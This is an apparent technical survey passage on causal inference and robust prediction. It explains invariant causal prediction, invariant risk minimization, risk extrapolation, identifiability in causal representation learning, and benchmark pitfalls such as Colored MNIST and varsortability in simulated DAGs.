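Invariant causal prediction uses differences between environments, and it looks for the parents of a single outcome Y instead of the whole graph. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from the fact that P(Y | parents) stays the same when environments intervene only on other variables. If P(Y | S) changes for some set of features S, then S cannot be the full set of parents. The method has three steps:

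1. For every set of features S, including the empty set, test whether P(Y | S) is the same in all environments.
2. Keep the sets that the test does not reject.
3. Return the features that belong to every set kept.

In the linear version, a fast form of the test fits one regression to the pooled data and checks whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in each environment.

The earlier worked example, with a cause X1 and an effect X2 of Y, shows how this plays out. In a second environment, the variance of X1 may rise from 10 to 40 and the noise variance in X2 from 1 to 5. With unlimited data, the tests give these results:

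| Feature set | Nothing shifts | Only X1 shifts | X1 and X2 both shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty set | Passes | Fails: variance of Y goes from 20 to 50 | Fails, for the same reason |
| {X1} | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| {X2} | Passes | Fails: slope goes from 0.95 to 0.98 | Fails: slope goes from 0.95 to 0.91 |
| {X1, X2} | Passes | Passes | Fails: weight on X2 goes from 0.91 to 0.67 |
| **Output** | Nothing | X1 | X1 |

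When only X1 shifts, {X1, X2} passes and predicts far better, but the output still leaves out X2 because the method looks for causes rather than the best stable predictor. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) prove in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* that the stable blanket does at least as well as the parents in some settings where people change their own features in response to a predictor. But keeping X2 is risky here because the training environments contain no information about what happens when its mechanism changes.

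If each test has a significance level of α, say 5%, then with probability at least 1 − α every feature in the output is a parent of Y. This holds because the true set of parents is one of the sets tested, and a valid test wrongly rejects it with probability at most α. If that set passes, the intersection of all the passing sets can contain only parents of Y. The guarantee requires only this one test to come out right, so the method needs no correction for multiple testing.

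The guarantee does not require faithfulness or knowledge of which variables the environments changed. A developer with a single dataset can create environments by splitting it on a variable that Y does not influence, such as the year of admission. In 100 simulated settings, Peters and colleagues found that invariant causal prediction kept false selections to the guaranteed 5%, while the rates for other methods, including GES and LiNGAM, reached 40% or more. LiNGAM was best at finding the exact set of parents in 54 settings, and invariant causal prediction was best in 23. They also applied invariant causal prediction to gene deletions in yeast.

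### Why the output is often empty

The guarantee only limits false inclusions, so a method that always returned the empty set would satisfy it. Invariant causal prediction returns the empty set whenever that set passes the invariance test, which happens if the distribution of Y does not change. If only X2 shifts in the worked example, Y is unaffected and the output is empty, however large the shift.

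*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) distinguishes two conditions that environments must meet. The first is that every set of variables that lacks a parent of Y gives different predictions in at least two environments. The second is that every set that contains a descendant of Y does too. When both conditions hold, the sets that pass the invariance test are exactly those that contain all the parents and no descendants, so their intersection is the set of parents. In the worked example, a shift in X1 alone meets only the first condition, and a shift in X2 alone meets only the second.

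For linear Gaussian models, Peters and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the method finds every parent if each feature has an environment that intervenes on it alone. One environment that changes the noise of all the features at once is also enough. For some graphs, a single intervention on the last parent in the causal order is enough.

With limited data, the output can also be empty because the tests are weak. When only X1 shifts, the method must reject {X2} based on a slope that changes from 0.95 to 0.98. A direct comparison of the two slopes would need about 650 cases per environment for an 80% chance of detecting this change at the 5% level. If the test misses it, {X1} and {X2} both pass, and their intersection is empty. Near-duplicate features can also drop out of the intersection. If two blood tests measure almost the same thing, a set containing either one may pass without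 the other, and the intersection then contains neither.

Patel simulated data with 1,000 features, four of them parents of Y, and narrowed the features to ten candidates before testing. With a sample size of 500, so many wrong sets passed that the intersection of all passing sets was empty. With 2,000, the output contained no false causes but on average only 41% of the true ones.

Hidden confounders can also make the method return no variables. If hazardous work is unrecorded and more common in one region, the test rejects smoking, the one recorded parent of cancer, and may reject every other set too. This failure is fairly safe because the method names no false causes. If some wrong set passes instead, Peters and colleagues show that, under further assumptions, the output will still probably contain only direct or indirect causes of Y.

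They also describe a version that allows hidden confounders if the environments do not affect them. It tests whether there are weights γ that give Y − γX the same distribution in every environment, which takes far more computation. *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (2026) develops another weaker form of invariance that allows for hidden confounders.

### Limits on discovery

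Faithfulness fails when two effects cancel. Suppose an hour of exercise directly reduces weight by one unit but also makes people eat enough to gain it back. Exercise and weight are then uncorrelated, so PC removes the edge between them. Because it did so without conditioning on eating, it makes eating a collider, exercise → eating ← weight. The resulting graph omits the effect of exercise on weight and wrongly shows eating as an effect of weight.

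Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but with limited data a near-cancellation does the same damage. Gao, Wang and Aragam (2025), in *Optimal structure learning and conditional independence testing*, calculate how much data an algorithm needs if at most one path connects any two variables. The sample size is of the order of

log d / c^α,

where d is the number of variables, c is the strength of the weakest dependence the algorithm has to detect, and α here measures how hard conditional independence is to test for that type of data. For Gaussian data, α is 2. Going from 10 variables to 100 therefore only doubles the requirement, but halving the weakest dependence quadruples it. A modified version of PC achieves this rate.

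The formula assumes a reliable test of conditional independence, but no such test is reliable for continuous data without further assumptions. Shah and Peters (2018) show this in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* for tests of whether X and Y are independent given a continuous variable Z. If a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which X and Y are independent given Z, it detects a real dependence at most 5% of the time, whatever the sample size.

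The test is difficult because no two patients have exactly the same Z, so it has to compare patients with similar values. A relationship that changed sharply between those values could always explain the pattern. The result also applies to tests of whether two conditional distributions are equal, which invariant causal prediction relies on. It does not apply if Z takes only a few values, such as yes and no.

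Analysts have to assume something about the relationships, such as smoothness. Shah and Peters propose regressing X on Z and Y on Z and checking whether the residuals are correlated, which is valid if both regressions are accurate enough. Even this test can fail under strong shifts. In Patel's simulations it rejected the true set of parents at least 97% of the time, because the features nearly determined which environment a case came from. A test that Patel designed for such data had a false-alarm rate of 6% to 9%, against a target of 5%. Invariant causal prediction needs large shifts to be informative, but these shifts also make its tests unreliable. Data from real hospitals may be close to this situation, given how well classifiers could predict which hospital a patient came from.

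Computation is another limit, because testing every set of features means 1,024 tests for ten features and about a billion for thirty. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proves that deciding whether any useful set of features has the same linear regression in two environments is NP-hard, even if the covariances are known exactly. There is therefore almost certainly no algorithm that is fast in every case. Peters and colleagues suggest first shortlisting features with an ordinary regression method, which works if the list still contains the parents.

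Measurement error damages both approaches. Suppose the recorded Y in the worked example includes an error of variance 5. X1 and X2 are independent given the true Y, but their correlation given the recorded Y is 0.37, so PC keeps a false edge between them. If the error is in X1 instead, the slope of Y on the recorded X1 is 0.67 when the variance of X1 is 10 and 0.89 when it is 40. Because the slope changes, invariant causal prediction would reject X1, the true cause. This is the right result for prediction, since a badly measured cause is not a stable predictor.

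Selection of cases also creates false edges. PC would connect asthma and heart failure if it ran on the records of a hospital that admits people with either. FCI allows for selection, but its output is vaguer as a result. Feedback, as when insomnia and depression worsen each other, breaks the assumption that the graph has no cycles. Some methods for linear systems can handle feedback, and the basic form of invariant causal prediction works with cycles among the features but not cycles through Y.

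Glymour and colleagues recommend rerunning an algorithm on random resamples of the data and distrusting the output if it varies widely. They add that stable output can still be wrong, for example because a hidden confounder will cause the same error in every rerun.

### What a few extra environments add

Recent theorems show that data from several environments can determine far more about causal structure than data from one. In *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, Montagna and Locatello (2026) prove that a base environment and two others are enough to identify the whole graph, for any number of variables and any shape of the functions. *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025) had already proved this for Gaussian noise. The structural equations must be the same in every environment, while the distribution of every noise term must shift.

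The idea is easiest to see for X1 → X2. In each environment, take the slope of the logarithm of the data's density in the direction of X2. Subtracting one environment's slope from another's removes a term that depends only on the shared equations. Dividing one such difference by another removes the remaining factor that comes from those equations, which leaves

R2 = (g0 − g1) / (g0 − g2),

where g0, g1 and g2 are the slopes of the log-density of X2's noise in the three environments. R2 depends only on that noise, so it is independent of X1. The same ratio for X1 depends on both noise terms, so it is not independent of X2. This asymmetry shows that X2 is the effect. The comparison uses ordinary independence, which is testable, although estimating the slopes of a density from data is difficult in its own right.

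Montagna and Locatello need surprisingly few environments, only three. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) cites an older result that the number of interventions needed to find a graph generally grows with the logarithm of the number of variables, even when all the variables are recorded. Montagna and Locatello need fewer because they assume that all the noise terms shift while all the equations stay fixed. They also assume a form of faithfulness, no hidden common causes, no selection, and equations that allow the noise to be recovered exactly. The data can show that some noise terms did not shift, but it is not yet known what can still be identified in that case.

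Unlike invariant causal prediction, which requires the noise in Y to stay the same across environments, this theorem requires it to shift. Where the theorem applies, P(Y | parents) therefore differs between environments, and a developer who has found the parents still lacks a predictor with a stable error. If the noise is additive with mean zero, as in the worked example, only the error changes, but with other kinds of noise the best prediction from the parents can change too.

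## Theorems on learning causal features from raw inputs

The algorithms described so far take as input a table whose columns are meaningful variables. Given photographs, they would treat each pixel as a variable, and invariant causal prediction would search for a set of pixels that are the parents of the label "cow". No fixed set works, because a cow can stand anywhere in the frame, so the same pixel may show hide in one photograph and grass in another.

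Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, illustrate the problem using small black-and-white images. Some contain a horizontal bar, meaning a complete row of black pixels, and some contain a vertical one. A horizontal bar makes some behaviour more likely, such as a viewer pressing a button. A hidden coin toss decides whether the image has a vertical bar, and it also affects the behaviour directly. Both bars therefore predict the behaviour, but painting a vertical bar onto an image does not change the behaviour. The cause is the presence of a horizontal bar in any row, which is a function of all the pixels together. The pixels make up the bar rather than cause it. A method for photographs therefore has to construct its causal variables before it can look for causal relations between them.

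Experiments make this easier. Suppose a classifier sorts the images by how likely the behaviour is, which gives four classes here if that probability differs for each of the four combinations of bars. Chalupka and colleagues prove that, except in finely tuned cases, all the images in one class have the same causal effect. An experimenter can then test one image per class and will find that the four classes merge into two, one of images with a horizontal bar and one of images without. But most developers can't run such experiments and have only recorded images from a few environments.

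Some methods learn a representation whose relation to the outcome is stable, without identifying individual variables. Causal representation learning tries to recover the variables themselves, along with their graph.

### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, belongs to the first group. It splits a predictor into a representation φ, which turns the raw input into a set of numbers, and a final step w, which turns those numbers into a prediction. If φ(X) has the same relation to Y everywhere, one w should be the best choice in every environment at once. The objective is therefore

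minimize Σ_e R^e(w∘φ) over φ and w,

subject to: in every training environment e, no other w gives a lower R^e(w∘φ).

The problem is bi-level because each constraint contains its own minimization. For squared error and cross-entropy, the constraint means that the average of Y given φ(X) is the same in all training environments. This is weaker than requiring Y to be independent of E given φ(X), but either requirement can rule out useful features under label shift.

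In the earlier worked example, suppose that X1 and the noise in Y both have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in another. Least squares on both features gives X2 a weight of 10/11 in the first environment and 20/21 in the second, so no single w is best in both. Least squares on X1 alone gives a weight of 1 in both. Invariant causal prediction would still reject X1 because the spread of its residuals changes, but IRM accepts it because IRM compares only averages.

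Solving the bi-level problem directly is impractical for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues derive an approximation called IRMv1:

1. They replace the constraint with a penalty on how far w is from optimal in each environment. The distance between w and that environment's best weights turns out to be a bad measure. If φ shrinks X2 almost to nothing, the best weights blow it up again, so the penalty grows without limit as φ approaches the right answer and drops to zero only when φ reaches it exactly.
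2. They therefore use the gradient of the risk with respect to w, which is zero when w is optimal and changes smoothly.
3. A learner could still reduce this gradient by shrinking φ and enlarging w to compensate, without changing any prediction. To prevent this, they fix w at the number 1, and φ(X) itself becomes the prediction.

The result is

minimize Σ_e [ R^e(φ) + λ·(∂R^e(w·φ)/∂w at w = 1)² ] over φ.

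The first term is the ordinary training error. The second is large if multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the error in environment e. The constant λ sets the balance between them.

The worked example shows what each term contributes. For the predictor φ = a·X1 + b·X2, half the derivative in the penalty is

σ²·(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b²,

where σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Both values can give zero only if b = 0 and a is 0 or 1. The penalty thus rules out X2 but leaves two candidates, X1 and the useless prediction of 0 for every case, and the error term chooses X1. Pooled least squares fails the penalty, because its predictions are slightly too large in the first environment and slightly too small in the second.

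That solution requires an infinitely heavy penalty. With λ = 10,000, the best predictor still gives X2 a weight of about 0.12. Near b = 0, the penalty grows only with the fourth power of b, while the training error falls in proportion to b, so a small dependence on X2 always lowers the total loss. If X2 got stuck at 1,000,000, the predictions would be off by more than 100,000.

IRMv1 also has weaknesses that don't appear in the linear example. Its objective is not convex, so training may end in a poor solution. Checking a single rescaling is a weaker test than the original constraint. Researchers later found a counterexample with two binary features in which a predictor passes the check without being invariant.

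### How many environments IRM needs

Two environments were enough to remove one spurious feature. For the general linear case, Arjovsky and colleagues assume that the input is a linear mixture of a stable part and an unstable part. If φ keeps r linearly independent combinations of the d inputs, then invariance in more than d − r + d/r sufficiently different environments implies invariance in all of them. For an image of 784 pixels and r = 10, this condition requires at least 853 environments.

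Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, object that nothing in the objective controls r, so this result doesn't guarantee that the solution is a good one. They find an exact threshold for a specific model. The label y is +1 or −1. A set of invariant features has mean y·μ_c in every environment, and d_e spurious features have mean y·μ_e, where μ_e differs between environments. All the features have Gaussian noise, and the input is a linear function of them. With unlimited data from E environments:

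- If E > d_e, the IRM solution uses only the invariant features, under mild conditions.
- If E ≤ d_e and the spurious means are linearly independent, some predictor that uses spurious features satisfies the IRM constraint and has a lower error than the best invariant predictor. IRM will therefore prefer it.

The second case can occur with just two spurious features and two environments. Suppose that when y = +1, the features average 2 and 1 in the first environment and 1 and 2 in the second, with the signs reversed when y = −1 and a noise variance of 1. Each feature's relation to the label changes between environments, but their sum averages 3 in both when y = +1, so it satisfies the constraint exactly. A predictor that uses only this sum is right 98% of the time, compared with 84% for one that uses a single invariant feature with mean y and variance 1. In a new environment where both spurious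 features average −1 when y = +1, the sum is right only 8% of the time. A third training environment with averages of 1 and 1 would have ruled out the sum, because its average there would be 2 instead of 3.

The background of a photograph can vary in many more than two ways, and developers rarely have more than a handful of environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect d_e to be much larger than E for complex data.

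If the input is a non-linear function of the features, even having more environments than spurious features may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that works like this. When the spurious features look as they did in training, it uses only the invariant features. Otherwise, it uses everything, like ordinary ERM. It is invariant on all but a tiny fraction of the training data, so its penalty is close to zero. The fraction is at most

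exp(−d_e·min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8),

where ε > 1 sets how widely the predictor draws the boundary around the training data. With 1,000 spurious features and ε = 1.5, this is about 3 cases in 100 trillion, so no realistic dataset would reveal the difference. In an environment far enough from the training ones, however, the predictor behaves like ERM on nearly every case. If the spurious relations also reverse strongly enough there, it is wrong more than about 97% of the time.

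The theorem shows that a low value of the IRM objective doesn't guarantee a stable predictor. It doesn't show that a neural network would learn this particular unstable predictor. To do so, the network would have to recognise the training environments and switch rules outside them. Still, Rosenfeld and colleagues see no general remedy except training environments that roughly cover the possible ones, and in that case they expect ERM to do about as well as IRM.

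### Risk extrapolation and comparisons with ERM

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, use a simpler criterion, which is that the error itself should be equal in all environments. The main version of their method, V-REx, minimizes

Σ_e R^e(f) + β·Var(R^1(f), …, R^m(f)),

where m is the number of environments. A related version minimizes the worst error after extending the observed differences. If the errors in two environments are 0.2 and 0.3, for example, it may prepare for an environment as far again in the same direction, with an error of 0.4.

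Krueger and colleagues consider a linear model where the data include all the parents of Y and the noise in Y never changes. They prove that a predictor must have the causal weights if its squared error is equal across three different forced values of each feature. This is because the error of any other predictor is a quadratic function of the forced value, and a quadratic can take the same value at most twice.

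The condition on the noise matters. In the example with variances of 10 and 20, the causal predictor X1 has errors of 10 and 20, while pooled least squares has errors of 0.92 and 0.96. REx would choose the pooled predictor, which relies heavily on X2. IRM would do better in this example, but REx has an advantage under covariate shift. In that case the full input already satisfies the IRM constraint, so IRM has nothing to correct, whereas REx can give more weight to the environment where a model of limited capacity does worst. The negative results of Rosenfeld and colleagues also apply to REx.

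*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares how much data IRM and ERM need. Under covariate shift, both methods converge to the same predictor, and for large classes of models they need nearly the same number of cases. If the features include effects of the outcome, or if a hidden confounder links features and outcome, ERM remains biased even with unlimited data. In linear and polynomial models, IRM comes within √ε of the stable predictor's weights with a sample size of order 1/ε², so the guarantee requires sixteen times as many cases to halve the distance.

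This is a theoretical advantage for IRM, but it requires enough environments. The number required grows as n^p for n input dimensions and a polynomial of degree p, so going from 10 inputs to 20 quadruples it if the polynomial is quadratic. The guarantee also assumes that the model class contains the stable predictor. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that IRM will do better than ERM for a developer with three hospitals and flexible models.

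### Why one dataset cannot reveal the hidden variables

Causal representation learning assumes that hidden variables Z generate the raw input X through a mixing function g, with X = g(Z). For a photograph, Z might contain the position of an animal and the direction of the light, and g would turn these into pixels. The task is to invert g and find the causal graph over Z. The main obstacle is that different hidden variables can generate the same data.

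Suppose that two independent standard Gaussian variables determine a picture of a ball, Z1 its size and Z2 its brightness. Define

A = (Z1 + Z2)/√2 and B = (Z1 − Z2)/√2.

A and B both have variance 1 and their covariance is zero, so they are independent standard Gaussians too. A second model could generate A and B, calculate Z1 = (A + B)/√2 and Z2 = (A − B)/√2, and draw the same ball. The two models produce identical distributions of pictures, but in the second, changing A alters both size and brightness. The transformation between (Z1, Z2) and (A, B) is a rotation by 45 degrees combined with a reflection. Rotations by any other angle work too, so infinitely many models fit.

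Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that the problem also arises for non-Gaussian variables. For any two or more independent continuous variables, infinitely many invertible transformations leave their joint distribution unchanged while making every new variable depend on every old one. One way to construct them is to transform each variable into a Gaussian, rotate, and then reverse the first transformation. The result does not apply if g is linear and the variables are non-Gaussian, which LiNGAM exploits for recorded variables.

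The researchers also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods meant to separate hidden variables without labels. The random seed and the settings affected the results more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without knowing the true variables. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that the theorem covers arbitrary data, so a method may still succeed if real images have structure that favours the right solution. But the images alone can't confirm that the method has succeeded.

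Arrows between the hidden variables make the ambiguity worse. If Z1 := U1 and Z2 := Z1 + U2, then a model with U1 and U2 as its hidden variables and no arrow between them generates the same images. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of alternative model to show that data from one environment can't even establish whether the hidden variables influence each other.

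### What restores identifiability

Interventions on the hidden variables can distinguish the two models. Suppose a second environment raises the variance of the ball's size from 1 to 4 and leaves brightness unchanged. A and B then each have variance 2.5, and their covariance is 1.5. In the rotated model, the intervention has changed two variables and made them dependent, so requiring each intervention to affect only one variable rules that model out.

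Von Kügelgen and colleagues use this idea to prove theorems that allow any causal equations with continuous variables. If there are two hidden variables, an unaltered environment and one perfect intervention on each variable are enough, unless the distributions are finely tuned to each other. For any number of variables, two different perfect interventions on each are enough, which means ten environments for five variables. The theorems also assume faithfulness, a known number of hidden variables, and a mixing function that is the same in every environment. This function must be smooth, free of noise and invertible, so two different hidden states cannot produce the same image. Invertibility would fail if one object completely hid another.

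Even then, the data determine the hidden variables only up to their order and a separate rescaling of each. The method might return brightness first and size second, or the logarithm of brightness instead of brightness. Neither ambiguity matters much for prediction, since a flexible predictor can undo a rescaling. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also show that a suitable measure of how strongly one variable influences another is the same in every remaining solution.

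The interventions have to be perfect because a soft intervention may change only a variable's noise. In the model with U1 and U2, such an intervention changes just one of two independent variables, so it can't rule out the wrong model with no arrow.

A second approach uses several views of the same hidden state. In *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022) prove identifiability from pairs of samples taken before and after a random, unknown intervention. Comparing the samples shows what changed, but such pairs are hard to get outside a simulator or a laboratory because the rest of the scene must stay the same. Other multi-view methods use different sensors that record overlapping sets of hidden variables, with the aim of recovering the shared ones.

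Time sequences are a third source of information. If the hidden variables in one frame are independent of each other given the previous frames, the past acts much like an environment label, because it changes the distribution of each variable. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that build this structure into the model.

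Li and colleagues also distinguish two degrees of identifiability. Under component-wise identifiability, each learned variable is an invertible function of one true variable. Under block-level identifiability, which they consider often more realistic, the method separates groups of variables but may mix the variables within each group. Block-level identifiability can be enough for a stable predictor. If one block contains exactly the causes of the outcome and another contains everything in the background, a developer can use the first block without separating its variables.

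### Weaker assumptions about the environments

Perfect interventions on one variable at a time are rare outside laboratories. Two hospitals usually differ in several ways at once, and most of the differences are soft. The theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues for more than two variables also requires knowing which pairs of environments intervene on the same variable. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) prove in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* that, for single-variable interventions, this is equivalent to knowing which variable each environment intervenes on, up to relabeling the variables.

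Their own theorem drops all three requirements. Interventions may be soft, affect several variables at once and have unknown targets, and the mixing function can still be any smooth invertible function. However, each hidden variable must equal a function of its parents plus Gaussian noise, although a second theorem lets the size of the noise depend on the parents.

The proof starts with a variable Z_i that has no children. It appears in the logarithm of the joint density only through the term

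−(Z_i − f_i(parents))² / (2σ_i²).

The second derivative of this term with respect to Z_i is −1/σ_i², a constant, so differentiating once more with respect to any variable gives zero. A variable with children also appears in its children's equations, and if those equations are nonlinear, the third derivatives are generally not zero. The algorithm uses this difference to identify the variable that comes last in the causal order. It then finds that variable's parents, sets the variable aside and repeats with the rest until it has the whole graph.

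| | von Kügelgen and colleagues | Ng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden equations | Any | Gaussian noise; not linear in every environment |
| Interventions | Perfect, one variable at a time, matched in pairs | Any kind, with unknown targets |
| Environments for a chain of 3 variables | 6 | At least 14 |
| Environments for a chain of 10 variables | 20 | At least 56 |
| Remaining ambiguity | Order and scale | Order, scale and mixing with certain parents |

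The last row means that a recovered variable may be a blend of the true variable and some of its parents. A parent can be in the blend only if it is also a parent of every child of that variable. In the chain Z1 → Z2 → Z3, Z1 and Z2 are recovered unmixed, but the recovered Z3 may contain some of Z2.

This ambiguity is mostly harmless for predicting from causes. If the outcome is part of the hidden graph and Z2 is one of its parents, any variable blended into Z2 must also be a parent of the outcome. The recovered parents together therefore contain exactly the same information as the true ones, so a predictor that uses all of them loses nothing.

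### Which assumptions a developer could check

The weaker theorem replaces requirements that are often false with one that is very hard to verify. The environments must differ enough that certain vectors of first, second and third derivatives of the hidden variables' log-density are linearly independent at every value of those variables. This assumption is meant to make it possible to recover the hidden variables, but nobody can calculate the derivatives until those variables have been recovered. Ng and colleagues show that the condition holds almost surely if each environment draws its equations and noise levels at random. Real hospitals are not random draws, and they may share equipment and guidelines.

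Environments are easier to count than hidden variables, and their number alone will rule out many applications. The number of hidden variables in a photograph of a cow, for example, depends on whether one counts the cow as a single variable or counts the position of each leg separately.

Researchers can partly check whether the mixing function stays the same by looking at equipment records. If one hospital replaces its scanner, the same patient produces a different image, and neither theorem applies. The theorems therefore don't cover a common kind of shift, which includes the sepsis example where two hospitals used different monitors. For the same reason, different camera types, a standard example of environments, generally can't be used as environments here.

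Real sensors also add noise, while most of these theorems assume that g has none. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) addresses estimation from limited, noisy samples, but it assumes linear mixing and requires the developer to already know the graph and the intervention targets.

Researchers who know the true hidden variables for a sample of images can test invertibility by training an ordinary supervised model to predict those variables from the images. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) did this for a light tunnel, a laboratory device with adjustable lamps and polarizing filters, and the model recovered the settings reliably. The test was possible only because the researchers had chosen the settings themselves.

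## Experiments on simulated data and altered images

When researchers build the causal structure of a dataset themselves, they know which features are stable and which graph is correct, so they can check a method's output against the truth. But they may also build in, often without noticing, a pattern that makes the task easier than it would be on real data.

### Colored MNIST

The best-known test of this kind alters MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues designed it to test IRM. They prepared the images in three steps:

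1. They gave digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and digits 5 to 9 the label 1.
2. They flipped the label at random in 25% of cases.
3. They coloured each digit red or green to match its final label, except in a fixed share of cases. This share was 20% in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

The digit is therefore a cause of the label, and the colour is an effect. A rule based on the digit alone can be right 75% of the time in every environment. A rule based on colour alone is right 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but 10% in the test environment. The shift gap in the table is the accuracy in the test environment minus the accuracy in the training environments.

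| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Shift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% | −70.3 points |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% | −3.9 points |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% | −0.5 points |

ERM relied mainly on colour. IRM made little use of it and came within about six points of a model given no colour information. But this result depends heavily on the size of the shift. Colour predicts the label better than the digit does when it disagrees with the label in fewer than 25% of cases, so a milder shift would have favoured a model that uses colour.

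Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that IRM had another advantage. Arjovsky and colleagues chose its settings, such as the weight of the penalty, partly by accuracy in the test environment, which a developer could not do. For each method, Kamath and colleagues instead trained 100 networks with random settings. IRM still had a clearly lower test error than ERM. But the IRM network that did best on the training objective had a higher test error than a model with no preference for either label.

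The experiment also can't show that IRM enforces the right kind of invariance. Arjovsky and colleagues note that a method could in principle do equally well by enforcing the anti-causal condition, under which the representation is independent of the environment given the label. Both this condition and IRM's hold for the digit, because the digits and labels occur at the same rates in all three environments.

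A second experiment used simulated linear data in which the outcome had ten causes and ten effects. Some versions had a hidden confounder or mixed the features together. IRM estimated the weights most accurately in all eight versions. Invariant causal prediction rejected most of the features, including true causes.

### When practical IRM relies on colour

IRMv1, the practical version of IRM, checks only whether rescaling all the predictions would reduce the error. Kamath and colleagues show that an unstable predictor can pass this check. They reduce Colored MNIST to two features, the digit group and the colour, each of which indicates a label of +1 or −1. IRMv1 finds the stable predictor with the original proportions. In their counterexample, the digit disagrees with the label in only 10% of cases, while the colour disagrees in 20% and 25% of cases in the two training environments and 90%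 in the test environment.

| Method | Prediction when both point to +1 | Prediction when only the digit points to +1 | Loss in the two training environments | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with an infinitely heavy penalty | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 |

The loss is half the mean squared error, and predicting 0 for every case gives a loss of 0.5. IRMv1 depends on colour even more than ERM does, although the digit predicts the label better than colour does in both training environments. IRMv1's dependence on colour grew as Kamath and colleagues increased the weight of the penalty.

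The reason is that two errors cancel. In the first training environment, the average label is 0.95 when both features point to +1 and 0.38 when only the digit does. The IRMv1 predictor is slightly too confident in the first case and not confident enough in the second, so rescaling all its predictions would not help. Let a and b be the predictions in the two cases, and let β be the share of cases where colour disagrees with the label. The slope that IRMv1 penalizes is

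0.9a² + 0.1b² − 0.9a + 0.1b − β(0.8a² − 0.8b² − a + b).

This is linear in β, so if it is zero in two environments it is zero in all of them, and adding more environments cannot rule the predictor out. IRMv1 picks the passing predictor with the lowest training error, which would be the stable one only if colour disagreed with the label in roughly 29% to 71% of cases on average across the training environments.

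The failure affects the predictors' confidence, not their accuracy. All three choose a label based on the digit, so each is right 90% of the time even in the test environment. The failure would matter more to a doctor who needs a reliable risk estimate than to someone who needs only a yes or no. It was milder in neural networks trained on the images, where IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. IRMv1 was more clearly worse than ERM when the network processed the digit and the colour separately.

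Kamath and colleagues also show that exact constraints are fragile when data are limited. In one example, the digit disagrees with the label in exactly 25% of cases in each of three environments, and the method finds the stable predictor. If sampling error changes these shares to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, with similarly small changes for colour, the method predicts 0 for every case.

### Variances that reveal the causal order

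To test a causal discovery algorithm, researchers usually draw a random graph with random weights on its arrows, simulate data from it and count how many arrows the algorithm recovers. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, found that the variances in such data often reveal the causal order. Each variable inherits variance from its causes and adds its own noise, so variance tends to grow along the causal order. In the earlier worked example, the variances of X1, Y and X2 are 10, 20 and 21, so sorting the variables by variance gives the correct order.

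Some leading algorithms depend on this pattern. NOTEARS, for example, looks for the graph without cycles whose linear equations predict all the variables with the lowest total squared error. Suppose A has variance 1 and B := A + noise with variance 1. The graph A → B leaves all of A's variance and half of B's unexplained, for a total error of 2. The graph B → A leaves all of B's variance, which is 2, and half of A's, for a total of 2.5. The algorithm correctly chooses A → B. Recording A in centimetres instead of metres raises its variance to 10,000. The total error is then 10,001 for A → B and 5,002 for B → A, so the algorithm reverses the arrow.

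Reisach and colleagues measure the pattern with varsortability, the share of causal paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in their linear simulations with common settings and above 0.71 in common nonlinear ones. They also wrote a trivial method that sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it. On the usual benchmarks, this method matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, a similar algorithm. When they standardized the data, giving every variable a variance of 1, NOTEARS and GOLEM could no longer recover the graph or even its equivalence class.

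Real data may contain no such clue, or one that depends on the choice of units. The scores of NOTEARS and GOLEM on raw simulated data are therefore poor evidence that these methods would find the causes of a disease in hospital records. The finding is not evidence against methods that are unaffected by scale, such as newer versions of LiNGAM.

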